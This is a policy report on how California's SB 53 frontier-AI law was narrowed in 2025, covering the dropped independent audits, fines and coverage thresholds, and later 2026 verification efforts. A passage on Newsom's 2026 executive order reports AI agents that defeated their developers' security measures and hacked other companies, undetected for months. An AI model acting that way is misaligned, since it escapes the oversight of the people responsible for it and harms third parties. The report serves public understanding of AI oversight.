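# Concessions in the 2025 Negotiations over California's SB 53

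## How SB 53 was written and rewritten in 2025

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law on the most powerful AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote it, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. It applies to frontier developers, defined as those that have trained or begun training a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, which only a few companies can afford. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents, which are dangerous events listed in the law, to the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES). A large frontier developer, one with over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must also publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which describes how it manages the risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar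 damage. The law also protects employees who report such dangers and provides for a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster.

The text of SB 53 changed seven times between introduction and passage. In July 2025, an Assembly committee added a requirement for independent audits and fines of up to $10 million. By mid-September, the bill no longer required audits, and the maximum fine was $1 million. How much the bill's backers conceded depends on which earlier draft the final text is compared with.

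### The 2024 bill, the veto and the Working Group

Wiener's earlier attempt, SB 1047, passed the Legislature in 2024. It covered models that exceeded the same computing threshold as SB 53 and cost over $100 million to train. It regulated conduct, while SB 53 mostly regulates disclosure. Before training a model, a developer would have needed safety protocols, cybersecurity safeguards and the ability to shut the whole system down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and the bill would have barred the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Outside auditors would have checked compliance against standards set by a new Board of Frontier Models. If a model did serious harm or put public safety in imminent danger, fines could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train it, and 30 percent for a repeat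 offence. This summary follows the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the staff analysis for that bill's last committee hearing.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047. His message objected that it selected models by size and expense while ignoring how people would use them. A large system would have faced strict standards even for basic functions, while a small specialised model, possibly just as dangerous, would have faced none. Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". On the day of the veto he announced a group of experts to help develop guardrails, according to the Assembly Appropriations Committee's *SB 53* (2025). (SB 53 still selects models by computing power, the feature that the veto message criticised. The larger difference is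 in how little it demands of the developers it selects.)

Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley led the group. Their California Report on Frontier AI Policy, published on 17 June 2025, recommended that developers disclose how they assess and reduce risks, and that the state combine compulsory incident reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. It suggested extending whistleblower protection beyond breaches of the law, since a company can ignore its own safety policy without doing anything illegal. It also favoured third-party evaluation. For deciding which developers to regulate, the report favoured thresholds that the state could revise and advised against generic ones based on company size.

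The report did not endorse any particular bill, as one of SB 53's sponsors, the Secure AI Project, noted in a letter reproduced in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a floor analysis from early September. Both sides could therefore cite the report. Wiener presented SB 53 as putting the group's advice into law, and trade associations quoted the passage on company size against him.

### From a whistleblower bill to a transparency bill

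Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, five months before the report came out. The official digests collected in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that from 27 February the bill had two parts. One barred AI developers from silencing or punishing employees who reported a critical risk, then defined as a risk of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The other created a consortium to design CalCompute. Both ideas came from SB 1047. The digests don't mention published safety plans, incident reports or audits.

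The Senate passed that version unanimously on 28 May, and the Assembly Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 1 July. The transparency rules that later became the core of the law were not yet in the text, so neither vote measures support for them.

Wiener amended the bill on 8 July, three weeks after the Working Group's report. The amendments defined a "large developer" as anyone who had trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Large developers would have to publish a safety and security protocol (the forerunner of the frontier AI framework), a transparency report with each new model, and their assessments of catastrophic risk from models in internal use. They would also have to report critical safety incidents to the Attorney General within 15 days. The Attorney General could change the definition of a large developer by regulation and could sue over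 violations, but the text left the size of the fine blank.

Eight days later the bill came before the Assembly's privacy committee, chaired by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the analysis for the 16 July hearing, summarised amendments that staff had prepared to bring in more of the Working Group's advice. Developers would disclose the capability thresholds they used to judge a model dangerous, and say whether they could shut a model down. They would tell law enforcement within 24 hours about an incident that posed an imminent threat. Annual third-party audits would begin in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The amendments also specified the penalties. To spare smaller start-ups, the committee narrowed the bill to developers with at least $100 million in annual revenue.

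Wiener later called these "jointly agreed upon amendments". The resulting text, in print from 17 July, is the July committee text, the strictest version of the bill.

### August and September

The Assembly Appropriations Committee, which examines what bills cost the state, took up that text next. Its staff reported that the Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first fiscal year and $2 million a year after that. On 20 August the committee put SB 53 on its suspense file, a holding list for bills with significant costs. The committee cleared the list on 29 August, going through 261 Senate bills in one hearing.

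The Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Preliminary Results* (2025) records in one sentence that SB 53 passed with the audit requirement removed and the revenue threshold raised from $100 million to $500 million. In the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2025), the chair, Buffy Wicks, reads out this result and moves straight to the next bill. She had opened the hearing by citing the state's budget problems, but she gave no explanation specific to SB 53, and developers, not the state, would have had to hire the auditors. These two cuts, among the largest made to the bill, came a week before the floor amendments of 5 September and appeared in print on 2 September.

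The 5 September amendments were much broader. They rewrote the definitions, divided developers into two tiers, moved incident reporting from the Attorney General to OES and renamed the safety protocol. Wiener said that he had "worked intensively with stakeholders including the administration" on them. Because the Assembly had substantially amended SB 53 on the floor, its rules required the bill to return to Bauer-Kahan's committee, which heard it again on 11 September. Each side could bring two witnesses, who had two minutes each. Bloomberg Government's *Sacramento's To-Do List Before Sept. 12* (2025) gave 12 September as the last day of the session.

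The committee passed the bill, the Assembly followed on 12 September, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes on 13 September.

| Date (2025) | Body | Text before it | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | Senate | Whistleblowers and CalCompute only | 37–0 |
| 1 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | Whistleblowers and CalCompute only | 12–0 |
| 16 July | Assembly privacy committee | 8 July text plus committee amendments | 9–0 |
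| 29 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | July committee text, minus audits, with the higher revenue line | 11–1 |
| 11 September | Assembly privacy committee, rehearing | September text | 12–1 |
| 12 September | Assembly | September text | 59–7 |
| 13 September | Senate, agreeing to Assembly changes | September text | 29–8 |

These counts follow the legislative history copied in FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). Other documents differ on two votes. The later analyses by the privacy and appropriations committees both give the July vote as 10–0. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) gives the Assembly's final vote as 45–7, but that count appears provisional because a note says no roll call was available yet. The roll-call list in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) gives 59–7. The California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025) confirms the 29–8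 count.

### Who was at the table

In Sacramento, a bill's "sponsor" is usually an outside organisation that works on it with its "author", the legislator. SB 53 had three sponsors: Encode, a youth-led AI advocacy group; Economic Security California Action, the main advocate for CalCompute; and the Secure AI Project, which campaigned for the safety provisions. A coalition of unions, child-safety organisations and AI safety groups supported the sponsors.

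Anthropic was the only major frontier developer among the registered supporters. At the September rehearing, the committee's vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked Wiener why the large platforms had taken no position. He said he could not speak for them.

Trade associations made most of industry's case against the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed it unless Wiener amended it further. Chamber of Progress, another technology trade group, opposed it outright. All four sent representatives to the 11 September hearing, where CalChamber and TechNet thanked Wiener for his work, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Despite the amendments, none of the four dropped its objections or became publicly neutral.

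The role of the governor's office is harder to trace. Nobody from the office testified at the rehearing. At the hearing, Wiener mentioned the office's part in the September text, and Adam Billen, Encode's vice president of public policy, described the final amendments as the product of negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders.

Advocacy groups cannot amend a bill. The bill's author carries the text, committees and the full house vote on changes, and sponsors choose whether to keep backing the result. Saying that "advocates conceded" a provision therefore means that the sponsors accepted its loss and kept supporting the bill. All three sponsors did so. Billen and Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action testified for the bill on 11 September, and a representative of the Secure AI Project added its support.

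The Appropriations results sheet gives some reason to doubt that the August cuts to SB 53 were Wiener's idea. It lists some bills, including four others by Wiener, as passing "with author's amendments", but it lists SB 53 as passing "as amended". The sheet does not define the difference between the two phrases.

### The thirteen changes

For the rehearing, the privacy committee's staff listed the main ways the bill had narrowed "to address opposition concerns" since they last saw it. Their list did not include the dates below.

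| Change since the July committee text | Date (2025) |
|---|---|
| No independent audits from 2030 | 29 August |
| Revenue line for a large developer up from $100 million to $500 million | 29 August |
| No coverage of foundation models below the computing threshold | 5 September |
| Annual advice from the Department of Technology in place of the Attorney General's power to redefine covered developers | 5 September |
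| Narrower definitions, with "dangerous capabilities" now part of "catastrophic risk" | 5 September |
| New exemptions, among them publicly available information, loss of equity value and lawful federal activity | 5 September |
| Frontier AI frameworks, for large developers only, in place of safety and security protocols; simpler disclosures; a lighter transparency report for smaller frontier developers | 5 September |
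| Actual harm now necessary for certain kinds of critical safety incident | 5 September |
| Good-faith, reasonable statements exempt from the ban on false or misleading ones | 5 September |
| Maximum fine down from $10 million to $1 million | 5 September |
| No whistleblower protection for contractors | 5 September |
| Preemption of local rules on frontier models | 5 September |
| Confidential summaries to OES in place of public risk assessments for internal use | 5 September |

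The staff combined the August and September rounds of amendments, and so did the next floor analysis, also titled the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), which repeated all thirteen items as "recent amendments". A reader could therefore easily misdate every change to 5 September. The Appropriations sheet settles the dates for the audits and the revenue line. The official digests give direct evidence for some of the others, since the Attorney General's rulemaking power disappears and the local preemption clause appears only in the 5 September version. The remaining dates are inferred by elimination, because the Appropriations sheet lists no other change to SB 53. The floor analysis of the 2 September text still shows contractors as protected, but it is weak evidence because it also describes duties for operators of computing clusters, which belonged to SB 1047 and appear in none of SB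 53's digests.

The list also deliberately records only how the bill shrank. Wiener's summary at the rehearing included a duty to review the safety framework every year, and Billen stressed that smaller developers now had disclosure duties. The July committee text had left out companies under $100 million in revenue altogether, so those disclosure duties were an addition.

### Which earlier text to compare

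SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, whereas New York's RAISE Act, a similar bill that the state's legislature passed in June 2025, allowed 72 hours. The 15-day deadline was already in SB 53's 8 July text, before the privacy committee or Appropriations had changed the transparency rules, and no later amendment lengthened it, so it was not a concession made in those negotiations. The only change required faster reporting. The July committee amendments added a 24-hour rule for imminent threats, which survived into law.

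Audits are an example of the opposite error. SB 1047 required them, the 8 July text of SB 53 did not, and the July committee text did, but the requirement was gone again by the end of August. The final law therefore lost nothing on audits compared with what Wiener proposed on 8 July, but compared with the committee text it lost a duty that had been in the bill for about six weeks and would have begun in 2030. The fine cannot be compared with the 8 July text because that text contained no figure.

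The July committee text is the fairest baseline for measuring the concessions made in August and September, because it was the version being negotiated and the one the privacy committee's staff used for their list. Measuring from it exaggerates how far the bill fell short of Wiener's opening proposal, since some of the provisions later removed had been added only in July, on the committee's initiative.

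## Independent safety audits

Before the privacy committee added audits to SB 53, the text of 8 July 2025 let developers decide whether to use third parties to assess catastrophic risk. Developers had to explain in their safety protocols to what extent they would do so, and to publish the results of any assessment that a contractor made under the protocol.

Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act in their analysis for the 16 July hearing. They wrote that "arguably the most significant difference" was that New York's bill included third-party audits. They added that the Working Group report had also called for independent evaluation, and that SB 53 did not yet reflect that advice. Wiener agreed to add audits.

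New York was a weaker precedent than the analysis suggests. The analysis's footnote links to a print of the RAISE Act labelled "A", and bills change between prints, so the link does not show that the version New York passed in June still required audits. In September the same committee's staff repeated most of the comparison but omitted the passage on audits without explanation. SB 1047 is a stronger precedent because the California Legislature's digest of that bill describes yearly independent audits from 1 January 2026.

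### How the audit would have worked

Each year from 1 January 2030, a large developer would have had to hire an independent auditor to report on whether it had "substantially complied" with its own safety and security protocol. The auditor would also have had to report any serious failures to comply in the previous year, and whether any part of the protocol was too unclear to judge compliance.

If a company's protocol promised to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and to hold back any model that scored above a stated threshold, an auditor could check when the tests took place, what the scores were and when the model came out. If the protocol promised only "appropriate" testing, the auditor could hardly find a breach, but would have had to report that the promise was too vague to check. Without that requirement, a company could have made its audit easier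 to pass by writing a vaguer protocol.

The developer would have had to give the auditor everything it had produced to comply with the law, plus any other material "reasonably necessary" for the assessment. The auditor would have needed at least one person with expertise in corporate compliance and at least one with technical expertise in the safety of foundation models (large general-purpose models). Within 30 days of finishing, the auditor would have had to send the Attorney General a high-level summary that fairly presented the outcome. The audit rules would have barred the auditor from knowingly misstating or omitting an important fact in the summary or the full report. An auditor who broke the rules would have faced a fine of up to $10,000.

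The public would have learned little from all this. The developer had to keep the full report for five years but did not have to publish it. The Attorney General could pass the summaries to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, and would have drawn on them for an annual report, but only in anonymised and aggregated form. The summaries were also exempt from California's public records law. A reader of the annual report might have discovered that some company had broken its own protocol without discovering which. (With so few companies in scope, a good guess might have been possible.)

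SB 1047's audit was stronger on both counts, because the auditor would have checked compliance with the safety duties in the bill itself and the Attorney General could have demanded the unredacted report. In September 2025, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also described the deleted SB 53 audits as "for compliance with the bill". The July clause was narrower, because the audit would have checked a developer's compliance with a document that the developer had written.

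The clause also said little about what made an auditor independent. The developer would have chosen the auditor, and no state agency was responsible for approving auditors or setting standards for their work. A $10,000 fine would probably have been small compared with the fee for auditing a frontier developer, so it offered only modest protection against an auditor who wanted to please a client.

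### What it would not have tested

The audit would have covered whether a developer's safety protocol was clear and whether the developer had followed it, not whether its models were safe. The auditor would not have had to run the model, repeat the developer's tests or judge whether the danger thresholds were sensible. SB 53 set no minimum standard for a protocol, so a developer could have passed every year by following a lax but clearly written one, while a developer that promised more and missed an important step could have received a worse report. If anything, this would have given cautious legal departments a reason to promise less. The main pressure against doing so was that outsiders could read a weak protocol and criticise it.

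This limits how much the Working Group's report supports the clause. The report's case for third-party evaluation, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted it in July, was largely about assessing the risks of models. The report said that thousands of outside people could look for problems, far more than any company employs, and that they would bring backgrounds that developers' own staff lack. They would also be independent, which the report tied to "a lack of commercial and contractual entanglement with AI developers". It contrasted them with developers' own teams and with "second-party contractors". An auditor whom the developer hires to check its compliance records looks much like one of those contractors.

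The audit clause fits another part of the Working Group's report better. That part argued that outside verification would let companies prove they were following good practice, and that companies would compete on safety once everyone could see who fell short. However, the audit results would have stayed confidential, so rivals and the public could not have seen who fell short, and regulators would have gained most of the benefit.

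Outsiders can seldom tell from a published document whether a company ran the tests it promised, and ran them before the release they were meant for. The final law requires large frontier developers to follow their own frameworks and lets the Attorney General seek fines when they do not. Independent audits would have given the Attorney General regular evidence from inside the company. Without them, enforcement depends more on employees who come forward, incidents that become known, and contradictions in what companies publish.

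### The argument about the auditing market

The committee's staff argued for audits by analogy to a classroom, where no teacher would let students mark their own exams and expect complete honesty. They also cited the Working Group's example of energy companies, whose internal research had predicted serious harm from their products. Stronger outside assessment could have given policymakers reliable evidence of that harm sooner. The staff argued that accountability for AI developers should not "hinge on a catastrophic safety incident".

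The main objection was that too few people could do the audits. Commenters on the Working Group's March 2025 draft report described third-party evaluation as an immature field. It lacked agreed standards and a developed science of measurement, and evaluators had trouble getting access to the models. According to the July analysis, opponents had raised the same concern about other California bills on AI auditing, including AB 1405, which Bauer-Kahan herself had written.

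The committee replied by pointing to the 2030 start date, which left a "four-year runway" from the beginning of 2026, when the law would take effect. Staff also argued that governments should help grow new markets that serve the public but that ordinary demand does not support. On this view, the mandate would help relieve the shortage, because a firm considering training AI auditors in 2026 would have known that every large developer covered by the law would need an auditor by a fixed date.

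The clause partly answered the objection. The delay addressed the shortage of auditors, and the right to see materials addressed much of the access problem, but the clause did not address standards. Two auditors could have interpreted "substantially complied" differently, and no public body would have settled the matter without a lawsuit.

The objection about measurement science is weaker here, however, than it would be against a requirement to certify that models are safe. Checking whether a company did what it said it would do is closer to ordinary compliance work than determining whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The auditor would have needed to understand the tests, but not to invent better ones. The state of the market in 2025 was a good reason to postpone audits and write standards first, but a weaker reason to delete a requirement that the committee had already postponed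 to 2030.

It is unclear whether this argument persuaded anyone in August. The industry letters, as printed in the two committee analyses, do not discuss the audit clause, because the July letters responded to a version of the bill without it and the clause was gone by September.

### What the law still says about outside evaluators

By September, the bill no longer required audits, and committee staff had changed their description of its approach from "light-touch" in July to "very light-touch". The bill still included two disclosure requirements about third parties. A large frontier developer must describe in its frontier AI framework how it approaches using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. When it releases a new frontier model, its transparency report must summarise the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Neither rule requires a developer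 to hire an evaluator, and a developer that used none can apparently comply by saying so.

The earlier, much fuller disclosures came from Wiener's own text of 8 July, not from the committee. That text required a developer to publish the results of third-party assessments under its protocol, how much access the evaluators had before release, and for how long. The developer also had to disclose whether the evaluators were independent and whether it had restricted their work or what they could tell the public and government officials. Its protocol had to explain how far outsiders could reproduce its risk assessments. The committee kept these duties in July, and the September text reduced them to the two summaries.

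The loss of these disclosures has attracted less attention than the loss of the audits, but it took effect four years earlier, because the disclosures would have applied to new models from the start of 2026. A developer can now state in its transparency report that an outside group tested a model without disclosing whether the group had two days or two months, or whether its contract stopped it from publishing what it found. Some developers may volunteer such details, but the law does not specifically require them to.

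The September amendments also removed contractors from the whistleblower rules. The committee's staff noted that the rules therefore no longer covered outside auditors or red-teamers (people hired to attack a model to find its weaknesses).

### The idea returns in 2026

In September 2026, a year after SB 53 passed, California began to build the auditing system that the 2025 clause had assumed would exist, when Newsom signed two bills. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release from the Governor of California, describes both briefly. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, establishes a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess AI systems and models for safety and risk. AB 1405, the Bauer-Kahan bill that faced the market objection in 2025, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their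 independence, transparency and integrity.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed a draft of the verification scheme, which provided for two kinds of assessor. Ordinary auditors would check whether a system met California's legal requirements. The best qualified could become verification organisations, "effectively super-auditors", and judge whether a system went well beyond the minimum. A state commission would write both sets of standards and could suspend auditors or remove them from the register. The final arrangements differ at least in part, since the draft placed the commission in the Business and Consumer Services Agency, whereas the Government Operations Agency is now responsible for carrying out the new laws.

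The 2025 clause required large developers to hire an auditor but did not say how auditors would be judged qualified. The 2026 laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, provide for deciding who is qualified to audit AI companies, but verification under SB 813 is voluntary.

Newsom took up the missing obligation on 18 September in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), telling the Government Operations Agency to publish the application requirements and criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027. The order also sets a deadline of 1 December 2027 for what appears to be the groundwork for the auditor registry. Newsom also asked the agency for recommendations, by 16 November 2026, on whether several changes to the state's AI safety laws were technically feasible and likely to work.

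One possible change would require every large frontier developer to embed a verification organisation in its labs, where it would carry out periodic audits and evaluations. Another would require independent verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies must already file. A third was a "kill switch" for frontier models, which a verification organisation would test on an ongoing basis. (The order also asked about widening the definition of incidents that companies must report.)

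The governor had seemed to settle the subject a year before. The order justified returning to it by citing apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products, and AI agents that had defeated their developers' security measures and hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, described the order as reviving parts of the bill that Newsom had vetoed in 2024.

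The recommendations came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California, the agency drew on advice from OES and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Under the recommendations, the state rather than the companies would set baseline safety standards, and companies would undergo independent testing and verification throughout the training, development and deployment of their models. An inspector applying such standards could fail a company for having a weak protocol, whereas the auditor in the July 2025 text could only have reported that the company had broken its protocol or written it unclearly.

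| Text | What an outsider would check | Start | Who would see the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Compliance with the bill's safety duties | 2026 | Attorney General, in full on request; public, with redactions |
| SB 53, 8 July 2025 | No required check | – | – |
| SB 53, July committee text | Compliance with the developer's own protocol, and the protocol's clarity | 2030 | Attorney General, in summary |
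| SB 53 as signed | No required check | – | – |
| Recommendations of November 2026 | Safety testing and verification, alongside state-set standards | Needs new legislation | Not yet settled |

The recommendations don't bind developers until the Legislature acts, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, before either of the order's deadlines for that year. Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*, reported on 2 December that Newsom was planning a further order to help agencies carry out new AI rules quickly once they pass. Such an order could shorten the wait between a new law and its first inspection, but the law would still have to pass first.

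### Other states and voluntary auditors

New York and Illinois have since enacted laws similar to SB 53, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes both as inspired by it. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison for the American Enterprise Institute, lists transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as shared features of the three states' laws, but not independent audits. This does not rule out an audit requirement specific to New York or Illinois. The draft of New York's RAISE Act that California's committee staff cited in July 2025 cannot establish whether New York has such a requirement, because the state amended the act after passing it.

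Developers have started to give outside evaluators internal access, though no law requires it. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November, agreeing to let four organisations, including METR, assess its work from within. Under the terms described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), the assessors publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

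A wider commitment came in early December, when six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, as reported by Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

These arrangements weaken the claim that nobody is available to inspect a frontier developer. At least a handful of organisations can do so, and the companies evidently think that they can manage the security risks. It is less clear whether there are enough good auditors for every developer that a law might cover. Voluntary access also leaves the most important choices with the company, including whether to continue once an evaluator's findings become embarrassing. The July 2025 clause would have allowed a large developer to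 change auditors but still required it to have one.

### What the loss cost

As of December 2026, the removal of the audit clause in later amendments has not prevented any audits, because the first would still be more than three years away. No known breach of a safety framework in 2026 would have been detected under the July text but missed under the final law.

The sponsors gave up a commitment to a date for audits, which might have drawn firms and researchers into auditing and would have tested the committee's theory about markets. Singer, Cuéllar and colleagues conclude that California still needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". Singer had helped write the Working Group report, and Cuéllar had co-led the group. Opponents of early audits could fairly read this conclusion as proof that the market was not ready. Supporters could reply that the state removed the one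 provision meant to make it ready. Both may be right, and there is no way to know how many auditors would have entered the market if the statute had set a distant deadline.

The deletion also had political effects, though these are harder to weigh. Had the clause remained, advocates of tougher oversight could have responded to the incidents of 2026 by proposing to bring the date forward and let auditors test more. They now have to win support for mandatory audits again. But a weak audit requirement might also have become an excuse for doing nothing more, and the November recommendations are considerably more ambitious than anything SB 53 contained in 2025.

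The effect of the audit concession depends on what the Legislature does next. If it requires independent verification starting before 2030, California will have stronger audits sooner than under the July text, and the concession will have mattered very little. Otherwise, the concession will start to matter in January 2030, when the July text's audit requirement would have begun. So far, the cuts to what developers must disclose about their outside evaluators have had the larger practical effect, because those disclosure duties would already be in force.

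## Which developers and models are covered, and who can change that

The audit clause and nearly every other duty in the July text would have applied only to a "large developer". The Assembly redefined that term on 29 August and again on 5 September. On 5 September it also narrowed the set of models a covered company must account for. That change drew less attention than the revenue figures but has mattered more in 2026.

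### The test in each text

The 8 July text defined large developers by computing alone, so a company with one foundation model above 10^26 operations qualified whatever its revenue. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its July analysis that this threshold was ten times the European Union's, because the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations. In the same analysis, Wiener said the companies above the bill's threshold were spending hundreds of millions of dollars to train their most advanced models.

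The committee then added a $100 million revenue condition. The idea probably came from Anthropic, which had suggested a cutoff of that size in a transparency proposal earlier in July.

When the revenue threshold rose to $500 million on 29 August, the bill still had a single tier, so for about a week a developer with $300 million in revenue would have had no duties under it, however large its models were. The 5 September amendments restored some duties for such companies by dividing frontier developers into two tiers at $500 million in revenue.

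The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Newsom signed, counts a developer's gross revenue from the previous calendar year and adds the revenue of its affiliates. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share a controlling owner with it. A small AI lab inside a large retailer would therefore be a large frontier developer from its first frontier model, even if the lab had never sold anything. An independent lab whose annual revenue first exceeded $500 million in 2026 would become a large frontier developer on 1 January 2027.

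Revenue is a rough measure of what a company can afford. A start-up that has raised billions from investors but has little to sell falls into the lower tier, although it could pay for a safety team as easily as some companies above the line. (An investor's revenue counts only if the investor controls the start-up.)

Developers in the lower tier must produce the short reports and incident reports required of every frontier developer. They must also follow the whistleblower rules and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the Attorney General's fines apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that skips its report breaks the law without facing a fine under SB 53.

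| Text | Which developers | Which of their models |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July | Any with one model above 10^26 operations | Foundation models of any size |
| July committee text | The same, if revenue exceeds $100 million | Foundation models of any size |
| After 29 August | The same, if revenue exceeds $500 million | Foundation models of any size |
| September text | Any with one model above 10^26 operations; full duties only above $500 million in revenue | Only models above 10^26 operations, except in the whistleblower rules |

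### How smaller models dropped out

Under the July version of the bill, a company was covered once one of its models crossed the computing threshold. Its duties then extended to its foundation models generally. A foundation model was any model, regardless of size, that was trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The company had to describe in its safety protocol how it tested these models, produce a transparency report for each new one, and report any critical safety incident involving them to the Attorney General.

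The July text let a developer leave a model out of its safety protocol if the model posed no material catastrophic risk, but the protocol had to explain how the developer chose which models to exclude. For example, a company releasing a small model for phones would not have had to test whether it could help someone make bioweapons. The company would still have had to publish its rule for deciding that such tests were unnecessary, which outsiders could then have criticised.

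The September text replaced "foundation model" with "frontier model" throughout the transparency rules, and a frontier model is one that itself exceeds 10^26 operations. The same threshold now determines both which companies the rules cover and which of their models. The law excludes smaller models automatically, so a developer no longer has to explain why one is safe enough to leave out. The committee's staff listed this change third among the ways the bill had narrowed, but a reader could still miss it because the staff referred to reports on "a foundation model" elsewhere in their September analysis.

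The narrower rule is reasonable in some respects. A large company may release many small models in a year, and the July text would have required a report on each one, often with little in it. A single number is also easier to apply than a judgment about material risk, especially when the company itself makes that judgment. The weakness is that the danger depends on what a model can do, which the number doesn't measure because it counts only the computing that went into the model. The Legislature acknowledged this problem in the law's findings, which state that models "behind the frontier" may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that new legislation may then be necessary.

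### Three invented companies

The effect of these changes is easiest to see in examples.

| Company | 8 July text | July committee text | September text |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million in revenue, one model above the line | Full duties | Full duties | Light duties |
| $50 million in revenue, one model above the line | Full duties | No duties | Light duties |
| $5 billion in revenue, an old model above the line and a new one below it | Full duties, both models | Full duties, both models | Full duties for the old model; only whistleblower rules for the new one |

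The law dropped most of the duties proposed for the company with $300 million in revenue. The July committee text would have required it to publish and follow a safety protocol, publish its assessments of models in internal use and pay for audits from 2030. None of those requirements applies to it now. It also does not have to give employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers, which the law requires only of large frontier developers.

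The signed law is stricter on the company with $50 million in revenue than the July committee text, which did not cover it, but much more lenient than Wiener's text of 8 July, which would have treated it like any other developer above the compute threshold. Few companies with so little revenue can train a model above 10^26 operations, but a start-up with rich backers could. It is hard to tell how many real companies fall into either of these two groups, since AI developers seldom publish their training compute and private companies seldom publish their revenue.

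The $5 billion company keeps every duty for its old model but has almost none for its new one. It can release the new model without a transparency report, and its published framework need not cover that model. If the new model escaped the company's control and someone died as a result, the July text would have required a report to the Attorney General within 15 days. The signed law only encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold.

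The company would still be a large frontier developer even if it never trained another model above the threshold, because the definition covers anyone who "has trained" such a model and has no expiry date. Its duties would cover an increasingly outdated model.

Wiener has said that the whistleblower protections still reach smaller models. The signed text confirms this, with a limit. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of frontier models for its transparency rules, in the Business and Professions Code, but in terms of foundation models, which have no computing threshold, for its whistleblower protections, in the Labor Code. An employee who manages safety risks at the $5 billion company is therefore protected when reporting a catastrophic danger from the new model, even though the company need not report an incident involving that model.

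The protection binds only frontier developers, though. At a company that has never started training a model above 10^26 operations, an employee who sees the same danger in the same kind of model is protected only by California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also protects employees who report violations of its transparency rules, but because of the first change, those rules hardly apply to smaller models, so there are few possible violations to report.

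### The computing line in 2026

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, which puts them below the line. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported this from figures that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave on 4 December 2026 in his post *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that some of these models were well below the line and that some had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report.

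Anthropic remains covered, since one model above the threshold is enough and "most" implies that it has at least one. But for Claude models below the threshold, SB 53 doesn't require Anthropic to publish transparency reports, include the models in its framework or report incidents. The July text would have required transparency reports and incident reports for all of those models. Anthropic could have left a model out of its safety protocol only if it publicly explained its exclusions.

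The disclosure shows that publication was voluntary for most 2026 releases from Anthropic, a leading developer. It does not show that Anthropic told the public less about these models, because a developer can publish more than the law requires. But SB 53 was meant to replace this kind of voluntary practice because, according to its findings, some developers' voluntary reports were neither consistent nor sufficient.

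The strongest Claude models may well be above the law's threshold of 10^26 operations. In the comments on backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's top models, Fable and Mythos, used more than that. Nesov thought that Opus 5.5 probably did too, but that several earlier versions of Opus used less. If so, the law still covers the company's most capable models but not those just behind them. Nesov is an outsider, however, and had previously guessed much higher figures for the older Opus models.

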